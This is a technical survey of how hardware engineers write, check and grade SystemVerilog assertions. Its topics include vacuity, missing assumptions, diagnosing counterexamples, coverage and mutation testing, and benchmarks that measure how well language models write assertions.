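Trouble finding the right signals from the specification alone, which Zheng and colleagues describe, can also lead to vacuous assertions. A language model that guesses a signal's name, or misjudges the values it can take, may write a trigger that never occurs.

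Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, print an example. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write security properties for open-source chip designs, and then to translate them into SVA. This is the core of one assertion that they discard:

```systemverilog
(validCounter > 1) |=> (validCounter == $past(validCounter) - 1)
```

`$past` gives a signal's value in the previous cycle, so the assertion requires the counter to fall by one whenever it is above 1. Ankireddy and colleagues call it only "potentially vacuous", because the trigger never occurs if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. Whether the counter is stuck depends on the RTL, and a checker could settle it by trying to prove the version with `1'b0` on the right-hand side.

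The prompts in the paper's appendix instead give the language model nine theorems about vacuity and ask it to judge whether each property is vacuous. Several of the theorems concern only how much computation a problem needs, so they can't help the model tell which properties are vacuous. Across eight designs, 357 of 377 correct properties passed this screening. The remaining 5% is the share that a model labelled vacuous, not a measured rate of vacuity.

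One kind of vacuity does not depend on the design. Fisman and colleagues call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Their example requires that a grant eventually follow whenever the system is busy, and also whenever it is not busy. Whether the system is busy makes no difference, since the two halves together just require that grants keep coming. An algorithm can detect this from the formula alone, so such a screen would make sense before any RTL exists, although it would not catch the counter.

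Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, counted vacuous assertions from two published generators, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two designs:

| Design | Generator | Assertions | Vacuous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 | 29% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 | 23% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 | 22% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 | 33% |

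(The paper prints 35.88% in the last row, but 75 of 224 is 33.5%.) The percentages in the table are shares of the raw assertions, which can include ones that failed. Only a proved assertion can pass vacuously, so the share among proofs must be at least as high. It may be much higher, because on a third design, a serial port, the checker proved only 107 of SANGAM's 276 assertions and 27 of AssertionForge's 253.

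Mali and Karfa blame signal names that do not exist in the RTL. They show the effect with an assertion that a model wrote for a small adder:

```systemverilog
!tmp || (sum[0] == ~(a_in[0] ^ b_in[0] ^ cin))
```

The part in brackets is false for any working adder because it requires the lowest bit of the sum to be the opposite of the correct value. However, it only has to hold when `tmp` is 1, and `tmp` appears in the specification but not in the RTL. If the tool treats the missing signal as a constant 0, the assertion passes.

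Rates can be much lower than this, and the mean on the HierSVA benchmark is 2.7%. But rates from papers that use different tests may not measure the same thing. IBM's method replaced one part of the multiplier's property and found no problem, while Purandare and Somenzi replaced every part and found 20 vacuous passes.

Even a rate of zero on the most thorough test would not show that the assertions are strong. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, treat vacuity as only one way for an assertion to be weak, and also insert faults into the design to see which ones the assertions miss. The arbiter shows why they need to. Suppose a model writes this:

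```systemverilog
(req[0] && !req[1]) |=> gnt[0]
```

The assertion is that client 0 gets the grant in the next cycle if it is the only client requesting it. The checker proves this without any assumption about the clients, the trigger occurs in ordinary use, and replacing any of the three signals produces a counterexample. If we change the RTL so that client 1 always wins when both clients request the grant, the assertion still holds and still has a witness, but client 0 can wait forever.

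## What does a counterexample show to be wrong?

A counterexample shows only that the design, the assumptions and the assertion cannot all be right. *Debugging Missing Assumptions in a Formal Verification Environment* (Keng, Qin and colleagues) lists three possible causes: a bug in the design, a wrongly written assertion, or a missing assumption. An engineer typically cannot tell at first which of these is the cause.

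A fourth cause is a specification that does not define the correct behavior in the counterexample's case. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) accounts for this cause in a system where language models write both the RTL and the assertions from a prose description. One of its examples is a divider whose description omits division by zero.

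Specifications written for human engineers have the same gaps. *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off* (Li, Chen and colleagues) describes a block at Intel whose specification had 104 requirements, 78 of which the team had to clarify. One requirement was to set a register field when an input became active. It omitted that this happens in the next cycle, and only if the block is enabled. The team added those details only while debugging failed assertions.

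### One trace, four repairs

Suppose an engineer checks `a_wait_1`, which gives client 1 a grant within three cycles of a request, without any assumptions about the clients. The checker can return this run:

| Cycle | `req` (client 1, client 0) | `gnt` (client 1, client 0) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | Both clients ask. Client 0 does not hold the grant, so the RTL chooses client 0. |
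| 2 | 0 0 | 0 1 | Client 0 has the grant and stops asking. Client 1 withdraws its request. |
| 3 | 0 0 | 0 0 | Nobody is asking, and the resource is free. |
| 4 | 0 0 | 0 0 | Client 1's three cycles are over, so `a_wait_1` is false. |

The arbiter does not store requests, so once client 1 lowers its wire in cycle 2, the circuit has no record of the request. Whether this is a fault depends on the specification. Its owner has to decide if a client may withdraw a request before getting a grant and, if so, whether the arbiter must still grant it.

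| Owner's answer | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It may, and the arbiter still owes it a grant | The design | Store unanswered requests |
| It may, and it then loses its claim | The assertion | Accept a withdrawal in place of a grant |
| It may not | The assumptions | Add `m_hold_1` |
| Nobody has decided | The specification | Write a rule, then make whichever other repair it requires |

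To repair the design, the designer could add two bits, `pend`, that remember unanswered requests, and use `req | pend` wherever the RTL now uses `req`. In the same trace, client 1 would then get the grant in cycle 3, whether or not it still had a use for it. The repaired assertion would be:

```systemverilog
req[1] |-> ##[1:3] (gnt[1] || !req[1])
```

The trace satisfies this in cycle 2. `m_hold_1` is the earlier assumption `m_hold_0` rewritten for client 1. It requires that after a request, the client either is still requesting or holds the grant. Client 1 does neither in cycle 2, so `m_hold_1` makes the trace illegal.

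The arbiter's two-sentence specification does not answer the question, so the owner should add the answer to it whichever repair follows. *Requirement Template Paper* gives an example of such a rule, describing requests as "level signals, not pulses" that stay high until the acknowledgement arrives. It also tells the reader to treat such an input as an assumption about the surroundings, not an obligation on the design.

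### Guessing the missing assumption

Specifications rarely list assumptions, so an engineer who suspects a missing one often has to guess it, add it and run the checker again. Keng and colleagues automate the guessing. Their program first works out which input values caused the failure by keeping the circuit, starting state and assertion fixed and looking for the smallest sets of input values it could change to make the assertion hold.

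In the arbiter trace, the failure depends on four input values. Both clients make requests in cycle 1, and client 1 makes none in cycle 2 or cycle 3. Changing any one of these values prevents the failure, and the other inputs don't matter.

The program then generates candidate assumptions from simple templates and keeps those that contradict this combination. Each candidate needs only a small SAT query, which was 33 times faster on average than running the property checker. For the arbiter, the program would discard "client 1's requests last one cycle", because the trace satisfies that rule. It would keep "client 1 never asks" and "the clients never ask at the same time". Both make `a_wait_1` pass, but the first makes it vacuous and the second removes the conflict the arbiter is meant to resolve. The program could not propose `m_hold_1`, because its templates use only inputs and `m_hold_1`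 also uses the grant.

Keng and colleagues tested the method on open-source designs and treated every failed assertion as the result of a missing assumption. For seven failures, the filter cut the average number of candidate assumptions per failure from 166 to 24. They then ran the property checker with each of the 169 remaining candidates. Only 16 gave a non-vacuous proof, while 26 gave a vacuous one. No candidate worked for either of the two failures in a design called ddr.

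Using several counterexamples to the same assertion shortens the list of candidate assumptions, because each candidate has to rule out all of them. To get a new counterexample, the program imposes one of the corrective changes as a constraint and runs the checker again. Ten counterexamples cut the list by 38% on average, although sometimes a new counterexample was the old one shifted in time and removed no candidates. The full method returned an average of 28 assumptions per failure. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* describes a similar method that returns a small number of assumptions for a person to review. Keng and colleagues also present their output as hints, which seems right because the program can find assumptions that make a failure disappear but has no information about whether the real surroundings obey them.

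### When an assumption hides a bug

Adding an assumption takes one line and doesn't change the RTL, so it is a tempting fix even when the design is wrong. If client 1 sends one-cycle requests, adding `m_hold_1` makes `a_wait_1` provable, but the chip will still lose requests. The vacuity tests would not flag this proof, because client 1 can still make a request and receive a grant under the assumption.

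An assumption can also affect assertions that the engineer wasn't thinking about. YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS* warns that an assumption can hide counterexamples even to assertions that share no logic with it, and recommends placing assumptions on a design's outer inputs and outputs rather than on its internal signals.

In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) describe an assertion that a language model wrote for a processor's scoreboard, the circuit that tracks instructions in progress. The assertion failed, but passed once they assumed that the flush signal, which cancels instructions, was always 0. They consider the assertion correct and the inputs too loosely constrained. But processors do cancel instructions, and the assumption would exclude flushes from every other proof in the same run. Adding "no flush" to the assertion's trigger would leave the other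 proofs unaffected. Their system leaves all assumptions to the engineer, because adding them too early can let wrong assertions pass.

Switching off a failing check carries a similar risk. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, uses an arbiter with an assertion that Teros Technology's *prim_arbiter_tree* describes as a check that requests stay high until the arbiter has served them. In one block, the check failed during escalation, an abnormal operating condition. Chen, in *[otp_ctrl] Disable assertion due to esc_en failure*, disabled it entirely in that block and invited reviewers to propose another fix. Vogel, in *[prim] Allow disabling SVAs ensuring REQ is held until ACK*, replaced this kind of permanent switch with a signal that can suspend the check while the chip is running. Vogel explained that a violation in normal operation can lock up the system, so engineers have to be able to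 catch it.

One way engineers guard against unjustified assumptions is to write down a reason for each. Li and colleagues list input constraints in their verification plan as numbered requirements, next to the checks. The reason for `m_hold_1` should be the owner's answer about withdrawn requests, not the fact that `a_wait_1` passes when `m_hold_1` is assumed.

A stronger safeguard is to prove the assumption on the neighbouring block. *Designers work less with quality formal equivalence checking* treats this proof as an obligation. For the arbiter, `m_hold_1` becomes an assertion about client 1's RTL. Where such a proof is impractical, the engineer can check the assumption in a simulation of the larger system, as Li and colleagues try to do when a simulation is available. A violation there shows that the assumption excludes real behaviour. Finding no violation is weaker evidence, since a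 simulation covers only some runs.

Li and colleagues found 32 bugs in the Intel block, about 80% of them by proving all the planned assertions. They found the rest when coverage measurements revealed unexpected over-constraints and missing assertions.

The counterexample is also worth keeping as a regression test that engineers rerun after every change. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write such tests in *Verify the Verifier*. They inserted bugs into four OpenTitan blocks and kept 68 that the existing tests had missed. Model-written assertions exposed 41 of these, and for 36 the model turned a counterexample into a simulation test that reproduced the failure while the project's own checks still reported a pass.

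### Diagnosis by language models

Language models can also help to explain counterexamples, but most of the tests so far settle in advance where the fault lies.

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA tool that queries the property checker for the cause of each signal value and links the answers into a graph leading back from the failure. OpenAI's o3-mini then uses the graph to propose explanations and repairs. On 38 failures from a public benchmark, a language model gave the tool's best explanation an average score of 0.956 out of 1, compared with 0.783 when o3-mini received only the trace, the code and the failed assertion. In a stricter test, the first proposed repair made the design pass in 71% of cases with the tool and 61% without the graph. The tool's explanation score fell to 0.713 on two failures from a more complex processor.

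One of the errors they describe is accepting a signal because it matches the code. In a circuit that adds up its inputs, a "ready" signal was low just when new data arrived. Given an ordinary bug-finding prompt, the model calculated the signal's value from the RTL, saw that it matched the trace, and reported no bug. But the bug was in the line of RTL that set the signal. The model found it when the prompt required it to argue both for and against the signal being suspicious.

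Bai and Ren (2025), in *Learning to Debug*, gave o3-mini a store of lessons from earlier failures, which raised its first-attempt repair rate from 84.7% to 91.3%. Their cases and the 38 above come from SVA-Eval, a benchmark that pairs each faulty design with a known correction to its RTL, so it doesn't penalize a model that never checks whether the assertion is wrong. *AssertFix* (2025) instead assumes that the assertion is wrong, and classifies the error only as one of timing or logic.

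Krishnamurthy and colleagues examined the explanations more closely, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight counterexamples, again from designs with deliberate faults. The model named the right signals every time, but the right cycle in only four cases and the right mechanism in five. Three explanations were fully correct. In longer traces, the model sometimes reported the cycle in which signals first diverged instead of the later one in which the assertion failed. A revised prompt produced correct explanations in all six cases they tested without further hints, but that prompt stated the failing cycle, one of the details the model had been getting wrong.

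There is much less evidence on failures where the RTL is not at fault. Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues report two from industrial designs of more than half a million lines each. In one, the test environment miscounted tokens because it ignored an input path, and an expert rated the tool's diagnosis an excellent match. In the other, the environment lacked an input constraint. The tool's diagnosis described this as a failure of the design's "backpressure mechanism", but also identified the unconstrained input and recommended a constraint.

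Tan and colleagues make the model decide whether the RTL, the assertion or the specification is wrong. They measure whether the resulting designs work, but not how often the model chose correctly. On nine floating-point tasks, the counterexample step raised GPT-5.4's first-attempt success from 22% to 43%, but DeepSeek-Coder's only from 3.3% to 4.5%.

A failed assertion written by a language model still needs a diagnosis, because the model may not be at fault. Of the 167 assertions that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues, 86 failed even on the original designs, without the inserted bugs, and the study counts these as false positives. Yet in three of the four designs, the false positives accurately stated requirements from OpenTitan's documentation that the RTL does not meet. All 31 in a pattern generator came from a single contradiction. The documentation equates disabling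 a channel with a reset, but the RTL keeps the channel active if its pattern is unfinished. Somebody needs to correct either the document or the circuit. In the fourth design, most of the failed assertions allowed less waiting time than the RTL takes, which may well be the model's mistake.

A failure on the design under test may therefore not be the model's error, and its cause has to be identified. An engineer can first check whether the real surroundings could produce the run. If they could, the engineer can compare the assertion with the specification and ask the owner about anything the specification doesn't cover. If the specification requires what the assertion requires, the fault is in the RTL. Ankireddy and colleagues likewise treat a failed model-written assertion as either a wrong formulation or a possible bug, and their system found five bugs in a deliberately faulty version of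 OpenTitan. Counting every failure against the model would also reward it for copying the RTL, including its bugs.

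## How do engineers judge whether they have checked enough?

Even when all their assertions pass, engineers still have to judge whether they have written enough of them, because a checker tests only the behaviour that the assertions cover. If the arbiter's only assertion is `a_mutex`, which forbids two grants at once, a circuit that never grants anything will pass.

### Three measures of coverage

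The quickest measure is cone-of-influence (COI) coverage. An assertion's cone of influence is all the logic that feeds its signals, back to the circuit's inputs. In *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, Parmar, Singleton and Jacob point out that logic outside every cone is certainly unchecked, but that logic inside a cone may be unchecked too. Their example is a queue with a counter that feeds two flags, "empty" and "full". The counter is therefore in the cone of an assertion about the flags. Yet the checker can still prove that assertion after an engineer disconnects the counter and lets it take any value, so the proof doesn't depend on the counter.

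Proof-core coverage leaves out such logic and counts only the logic needed for the proofs. To bring the counter into the proof core, Parmar and colleagues add an assertion that it stays the same when nothing enters or leaves the queue. But an engineer could then swap the plus and minus signs in the counter's code, and both assertions would still pass. Engineers use mutation testing to look for gaps like this. They make such changes on purpose and rerun the assertions on each altered design, called a mutant.

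```text
COI coverage        = items in the cone of at least one assertion / all items
proof-core coverage = items in the proof core of at least one assertion / all items
mutation score      = mutants on which at least one assertion fails / all valid mutants
```

The items can be registers, lines of code or branches. For the arbiter, the four values that the RTL can assign to `gnt` are convenient items to count. They are `2'b00` in reset, `2'b10` when both clients request and client 0 holds the grant, `2'b01` when both request and client 0 does not hold it, and `req` in every other case. Replacing each of the three constants with each of the other three two-bit constants, and `req` with each of the four, gives 13 mutants. The table assumes each client keeps requesting until it gets a grant (`m_hold_0` and `m_hold_1`).

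| Assertions | COI coverage | Proof-core coverage | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(req[0] && !req[1]) \|=> gnt[0]` | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 13 |
| `a_mutex` | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 13 |
| `a_wait_0` and `a_wait_1` | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
| `a_mutex`, `a_wait_0` and `a_wait_1` | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 11 of 13 |

COI coverage is complete in every row because all four values feed the grant wires. The proof of `a_mutex` also depends on all four values, since any of them could be 11, but the assertion catches only the four mutants in which one of them is 11. The proofs of the two waiting assertions don't depend on the reset value, because each client gets its grant in time whichever grants are active at the start. These assertions have smaller proof cores than `a_mutex` but catch nearly twice as many mutants.

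This matters when a tool uses proof-core coverage as a target. *MicroAssert* (2026) describes a system that generates assertions for processors in rounds. After each round of proofs, the system finds the RTL statements outside every proof core and uses them to guide the next assertions. It repeats this until coverage stops rising. On the arbiter, such a loop could stop with `a_mutex` as its only assertion.

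### Changing the formula or changing the design

*Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) argues that vacuity checks and coverage checks are in many respects the same. Both repeat the verification after a small change, which is made to the formula in a vacuity check and to the design in a coverage check. If verification still succeeds, the changed part may have played no role in the original result.

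Replacing `gnt[0]` with false in the formula makes the assertion `a_wait_0` fail, so the grant matters to the result. Replacing `2'b01` with `2'b10` in the RTL, so that client 1 gets the grant whenever both clients request it, also makes the assertion fail, so that value matters too.

Changes that only remove behaviour from a design can never make an assertion about every run fail, because whatever holds in every run also holds in a smaller set of runs. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi therefore also check whether a change makes the assertion vacuous. In their example, a design obeys the rule that every grant to user 1 leads to a later grant to user 2. Removing that later grant breaks the rule. If the grant to user 1 is removed instead, the rule still holds, but only because it no longer has a grant to apply to, so the grant to user 1 matters as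 well. The design also gives user 2 an extra grant in one state, and removing it neither breaks the rule nor makes it vacuous. Chockler and colleagues treat such a state as a hint that the specification may be incomplete.

### A sign-off that stopped at 15 cycles

Parmar and colleagues at the toolmaker Synopsys applied these measures to a project that its team considered complete. The design was a branch prediction unit, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next. The team had simulated it extensively and then checked 141 assertions under 40 assumptions. More than 80% of the results were bounded proofs, which the team had capped at 15 cycles after studying the design and talking to the designers.

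Parmar and colleagues first tested the 15-cycle limit by generating cover points (events the design should be able to reach) inside the assertions' cones and searching for the shortest run to each, as Singleton and colleagues explain in the slides for the study. For several cover points, the shortest run took 16 to 20 cycles, so a search limited to 15 could not reach them. When Parmar and colleagues lifted the limit and helped the tool search deeper, 33 of the 141 assertions failed, all between cycles 16 and 20. This led them to four bugs in the RTL, each of which made the unit mispredict branches.

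They also looked for over-constraint by checking whether the design could reach each of 1,110 cover points with and without the assumptions. In the arbiter, this comparison would expose an assumption that the clients never send requests at the same time. The paper contradicts itself about what the comparison found, mentioning several over-constraints in its description of the method but reporting none in its results section.

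87% of the registers were in the cone of influence of at least one assertion, but the assertions caught only 70% of 2,150 injected faults. Parmar and colleagues reviewed the gaps with the designer and added eight assertions, which needed three more assumptions. They say the missed faults show that 30% of the design was untested. This is an overstatement, because the 30% is a share of the faults a tool chose to inject, not of the design, and a register can be partly checked.

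The missed faults led the team to checks that the designers' own review had overlooked. But all four bugs came from searching deeper with assertions the team already had, and the paper reports none from the eight new ones. In this project, at least, the depth limit seems to have hidden more bugs than the missing assertions did.

### Estimating the required depth

A search limit can seem plausible and still be too low. Without `m_hold_0`, a search of the arbiter to *k* = 3 finds no violation of `a_wait_0`, but a search to *k* = 4 does. Three steps are too few, even though the arbiter normally answers a request in one cycle, because the hardest case for client 0 is a request from both clients while client 0 already holds the grant. That can first happen in s1, and the assertion then allows three more cycles, so the search has to reach s4.

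Kim and colleagues, the Samsung and Oski engineers who defended bounded proofs, estimate the required depth from several kinds of evidence. They begin with latency, the number of cycles from an input to the output it affects, which gives a lower limit. Then they study the design's internal structures to find, for instance, how many cycles it takes to fill a queue or write to every address in a memory. They also write cover statements for awkward situations, leaving out coincidences between unrelated parts, such as a full queue and a counter rolling over, that may never need to happen together.

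Engineers also gather evidence while the proofs run. A coverage tool reports which lines of RTL the search can reach within the depth so far, and engineers need to explain any line it can't reach. If the first counterexample appears at depth N and the checker later finds no more failures up to, for example, N + 6, Kim and colleagues usually accept the greater depth. They warn of exceptions, such as a design in which one client can make requests only every fourth cycle. In that design, a failure might first appear at N + 8, and a proof that had reached only N + 7 would miss it.

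Kim and colleagues concede that many of these steps are subjective, so they use additional checks. When simulation finds a bug in the same design, they try to reproduce it with the checker. In one project, a simulation trace revealed a condition they had overlooked, and they had to redo the estimate. They also run searches that start from states deep inside the design.

Sometimes a checker can't reach the required depth. Kim and colleagues give the example of a block that hands out numbered tags to incoming requests. The block takes more than 1,024 cycles to run out of tags, far too many for any checker, and the interesting behaviour begins only then. They replace it with a simpler model that follows a single, arbitrarily chosen tag and can run out much sooner. A sound replacement only adds behaviour, so it can cause false failures but can't hide a bug. If the estimate of the required depth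 is right and the checker reaches that depth, Kim and colleagues regard the bounded proof as equivalent to a full one.

### How many faults do model-written assertions catch?

AssertLLM2, the benchmark that withholds the golden design, applies all of these coverage measures to language models. Its 83 designs range from audio codecs to processors and average about 2,900 lines of RTL. Wu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each design's documents as a structured specification, which human experts compared with the original clause by clause. In the main task, the model under test receives only this specification.

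The grader runs the model's assertions on the golden design and keeps those that the checker proves. It then runs these on 20 mutants of the design, each with a single fault, and counts a mutant as caught if at least one assertion fails. Wu and colleagues created the mutants by making small edits to the logic behind signals that the specification describes, such as swapping the branches of a condition, changing a constant or deleting a case. They used an equivalence checker to remove edits that did not change the design's behaviour.

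Six models each wrote assertions for every design three times. All but the last column give the average for a single run:

| Model | Valid syntax | COI coverage | Proof-core coverage | Mutants caught | Mutants caught, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
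| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 77.9% | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 89.2% | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

(A sentence in the paper puts the peak in the high 20s, but the highest figure in its results table is 18.5%.)

On average, the checker proved 22 of GPT-5.2's 30 assertions for a design, but those 22 caught about two of the 20 mutants. The low scores were therefore not due to a shortage of proofs. Most of the assertions were evidently true but too weak to catch many mutants. Merging three runs nearly doubled Gemini's score, so separate runs must often have caught different mutants.

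The measures also gave conflicting results on individual designs, as they do on the arbiter. Claude's assertions for a cipher called PRESENT had almost complete COI and proof-core coverage but caught only a moderate share of the mutants. Its assertions for a coprocessor called xgate caught some mutants despite low proof-core coverage. The quality of the document also affected coverage, and Claude's COI coverage for a trigonometry unit fell from 76% to 37% when it worked from the original documents instead of the structured specification.

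In the benchmark's second task, seeing the faulty design raised Claude's score on PRESENT and on a signal-processing design, to above its score with the golden design. It lowered the score substantially on larger designs, including xgate. Wu and colleagues suggest that on these larger designs the model sometimes followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

All six models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 caught a much larger share of the inserted bugs in the OpenTitan study. However, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues had the model look for anomalies in each faulty design before writing any assertions, and that is a different task from writing assertions in advance.

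### Mutants that break no rule

A mutation score can be misleadingly low when it counts mutants that the specification allows. The three assertions that express the arbiter's specification miss two of its 13 mutants. In both, the arbiter comes out of reset with one grant already active without a request. The golden arbiter starts with no grants, so an equivalence checker would keep both mutants as genuine faults. But both comply with the specification, which requires only that a grant follow every request within three cycles and that two grants never be active at once. An assertion that forbids grants without requests would catch these mutants, but it would enforce a rule that isn't in the specification. Assertions that stay within the specification can therefore score at most 11 of 13.

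A model could get all 13 by restating the RTL line by line as assertions, bugs included.

Wu and colleagues compared their 1,660 mutants with the golden designs but not with the specifications, so it is unknown how many mutants still comply with the specifications. Starting from signals that the specification describes should reduce that number. If, pessimistically, half of the mutants comply and Claude's assertions caught none of those, Claude's single-run score on the other half would be 23.4%, so it would still miss more than three quarters of the real faults.

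Other mutants survive because the checker can't observe the change. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write assertions for seven designs, and whenever the assertions caught fewer than 85% of the mutants, they returned the survivors to the model for another attempt. Six designs ended with scores between 90% and 100%. These scores are not comparable with AssertLLM2's, because GPT-5.4 had read the RTL as well as the specification. The seventh design, a memory controller, stopped at 36.8% after four rounds. Many of its surviving mutants changed timing settings whose effects did not appear within the proof's 500 cycles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count such edits among the "true equivalents", but a deeper search might have caught some of them, so a low score can also mean that the search was too shallow.

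*AssertGen* (2025) makes the broader objection that assertions don't need to catch a high share of mutants, because engineers usually write them for selected important properties. Its own system caught 31% of the mutants of a serial-bus controller, while two earlier systems caught under 2%. The argument is reasonable for a single assertion but weaker for a set that is supposed to cover a whole specification. Mutation testing can also be too slow, and the paper left out its largest design because the tests would have taken more than 120 hours.

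Engineers on a real project have no golden design, so they have to mutate their own RTL. If it contains a bug, one of the mutants may be the correction, and the score will penalise assertions that pass on it. Engineers also can't use mutants to find behaviour that the designer left out entirely. If the arbiter should remember withdrawn requests but has no code for doing so, no small edit to its RTL will show them that an assertion about those requests is missing.

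A low score is therefore most useful for identifying the changes that the checks failed to detect. For each one, the engineer can ask whether the specification forbids the changed behaviour. If it does, an assertion is missing or the search was too shallow. If the behaviour isn't covered, the engineer has another question to raise with the specification's owner.

### Chips that fail anyway

Good coverage of every block would not guarantee a working chip. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with the Wilson Research Group, reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. In an earlier Semiconductor Engineering report, *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, puts the historical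 rate at around 30%.

The drop since 2024 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2026 survey had 320 participants on chip projects, according to Siemens EDA, so 5% is about 16 people if all of them answered. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited participants in the same way, but earlier ones used industry mailing lists, so the older figures are a poor baseline. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a larger share of projects were processors and AI accelerators, which may be harder to get right the first time.

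The 5% is not a failure rate for formal checking. It does not separate projects that used formal checking from those that did not, so it can't show whether formal checking helped. In an earlier edition of the survey, only a little more than a third of chip projects used formal property checking, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*. Projects that do use it may apply it to only a few blocks. Respondents also attributed new versions of their chips to firmware, power, clocking and security problems, many of which lie outside any single block's RTL. Siemens EDA does not claim to have found the cause of the decline.

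The survey is a reason not to treat a complete set of proofs as evidence that the product will work. The proofs about the arbiter assume that its clients don't withdraw their requests early. If another team's firmware makes a client do so, the chip can hang even though every assertion about the arbiter is still proved.

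## How can a model's assertions be graded against a specification it has not seen?

A benchmark needs a reference against which to grade a model's assertions. AssertLLM2 accepts an assertion if the checker proves that it holds for a hidden golden design. But a golden design is only one way to meet a specification, so an assertion can be true of that design and still be wrong about the specification. Other benchmarks compare the model's work with a hidden assertion or a hidden formal specification, which avoids this problem but creates others.

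### What a proof on the golden design shows

An execution is a full cycle-by-cycle record of the arbiter's requests and grants in which both clients keep requesting until they get a grant (`m_hold_0` and `m_hold_1`). S is the set of executions the specification allows, D is the set the golden design can produce, and A is the set of executions in which the assertion is true.

```text
the assertion is sound:           S ⊆ A   (S lies entirely within A)
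the golden design is correct:     D ⊆ S
the checker proves the assertion
on the golden design:             D ⊆ A
```

A sound assertion never fails on a design that meets the specification. A correct golden design meets the specification, so any assertion that fails on it is unsound. An assertion that passes may still be unsound, because it may exclude executions that the specification allows but the golden design never produces.

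Suppose a model writes this for the arbiter:

```systemverilog
(gnt == 2'b00 && req == 2'b11) |=> gnt[0]
```

The assertion requires the arbiter to choose client 0 whenever both clients ask for a free resource. The RTL happens to work this way, so the checker proves the assertion non-vacuously. But the specification only limits the waiting time and forbids two grants at once. A mirror-image arbiter that picks client 1 instead meets both requirements but fails the assertion.

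Mutation testing doesn't expose the mistake. By itself, the assertion catches two of the arbiter's 13 mutants, so it looks useful.

Soundness isn't enough either, because an assertion that is true in every execution is sound for any specification but catches no violations. A set of assertions is complete if the specification allows every execution that satisfies all of them. Only a set that is both sound and complete allows exactly the executions that the specification allows.

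Zheng and colleagues describe success on a golden design as only a proxy for agreement with the specification. One task in the benchmark *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how weak that proxy can be. The model reads a randomly generated design and writes the assertion "most important to verify", and any assertion that the checker proves counts as correct. GPT-4o passed on one design by asserting that state 2 is always followed by state 0, 1 or 3, which are the three branches in the code it had just read. A program had generated the state machine at random, so there was no intended behavior for the assertion to misrepresent.

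### Comparing with a reference assertion

Kang and colleagues introduced a stricter test for the 79 expert-written descriptions in FVEval. The model receives each description along with the surrounding test code, and a tool tries to prove that the model's assertion and the expert's imply each other. If A is the set of executions that satisfy the model's assertion and R is the set that satisfy the expert's, the tool has to show both A ⊆ R and R ⊆ A. Differences in wording don't affect the result, and a standard measure of textual overlap had almost no correlation with equivalence (coefficients below 0.1).

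GPT-4o had the best score in 2024, with 45.6% of its assertions equivalent to the expert's. The score rises to 58.2% if partial matches also count, meaning assertions that imply the expert's or are implied by it. Kang and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity in the descriptions and argue that many of the partial matches are reasonable answers.

One of their examples is an arbiter that must never be on hold, busy or on a continued grant "at the same time". The expert's assertion allows at most one of the three signals to be high. GPT-4o's forbids only all three together, so it would miss an arbiter that is both busy and on hold. The expert's assertion implies GPT-4o's, which is the weaker of the two. (The paper's comment on the example has the implication the wrong way round.)

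Partial credit treats two different errors alike. An assertion weaker than a sound reference is still sound, though it may miss bugs. A stronger one may forbid legitimate behaviour. Partial credit can even go to an assertion that cannot fail. For the requirement that a write to a queue is eventually followed by a read, GPT-4o wrote this:

```systemverilog
wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop
```

The `$` means that the delay has no upper limit. By default in SVA, such an assertion fails only if no later read could satisfy it. A later read is always possible, so the assertion can never fail, even for a queue that never releases anything. The expert's assertion used the keyword `strong`, which requires the read to happen. Any assertion implies one that can never fail, so the expert's implies GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o received partial credit.

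Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, separate the two directions. They label an assertion "constraint tightening" if it is stronger than the reference, "constraint widening" if it is weaker, and "no relationship" if neither implies the other. Their system, SVA Generator, is a small Llama model that they trained on about 72,000 pairs of descriptions and assertions from industry. They tested it on about 8,000 more, grouped by how deeply the reference assertion nests its operators:

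| Nesting depth | Compile | Equivalent, of those that compile | Equivalent, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 87.9% |
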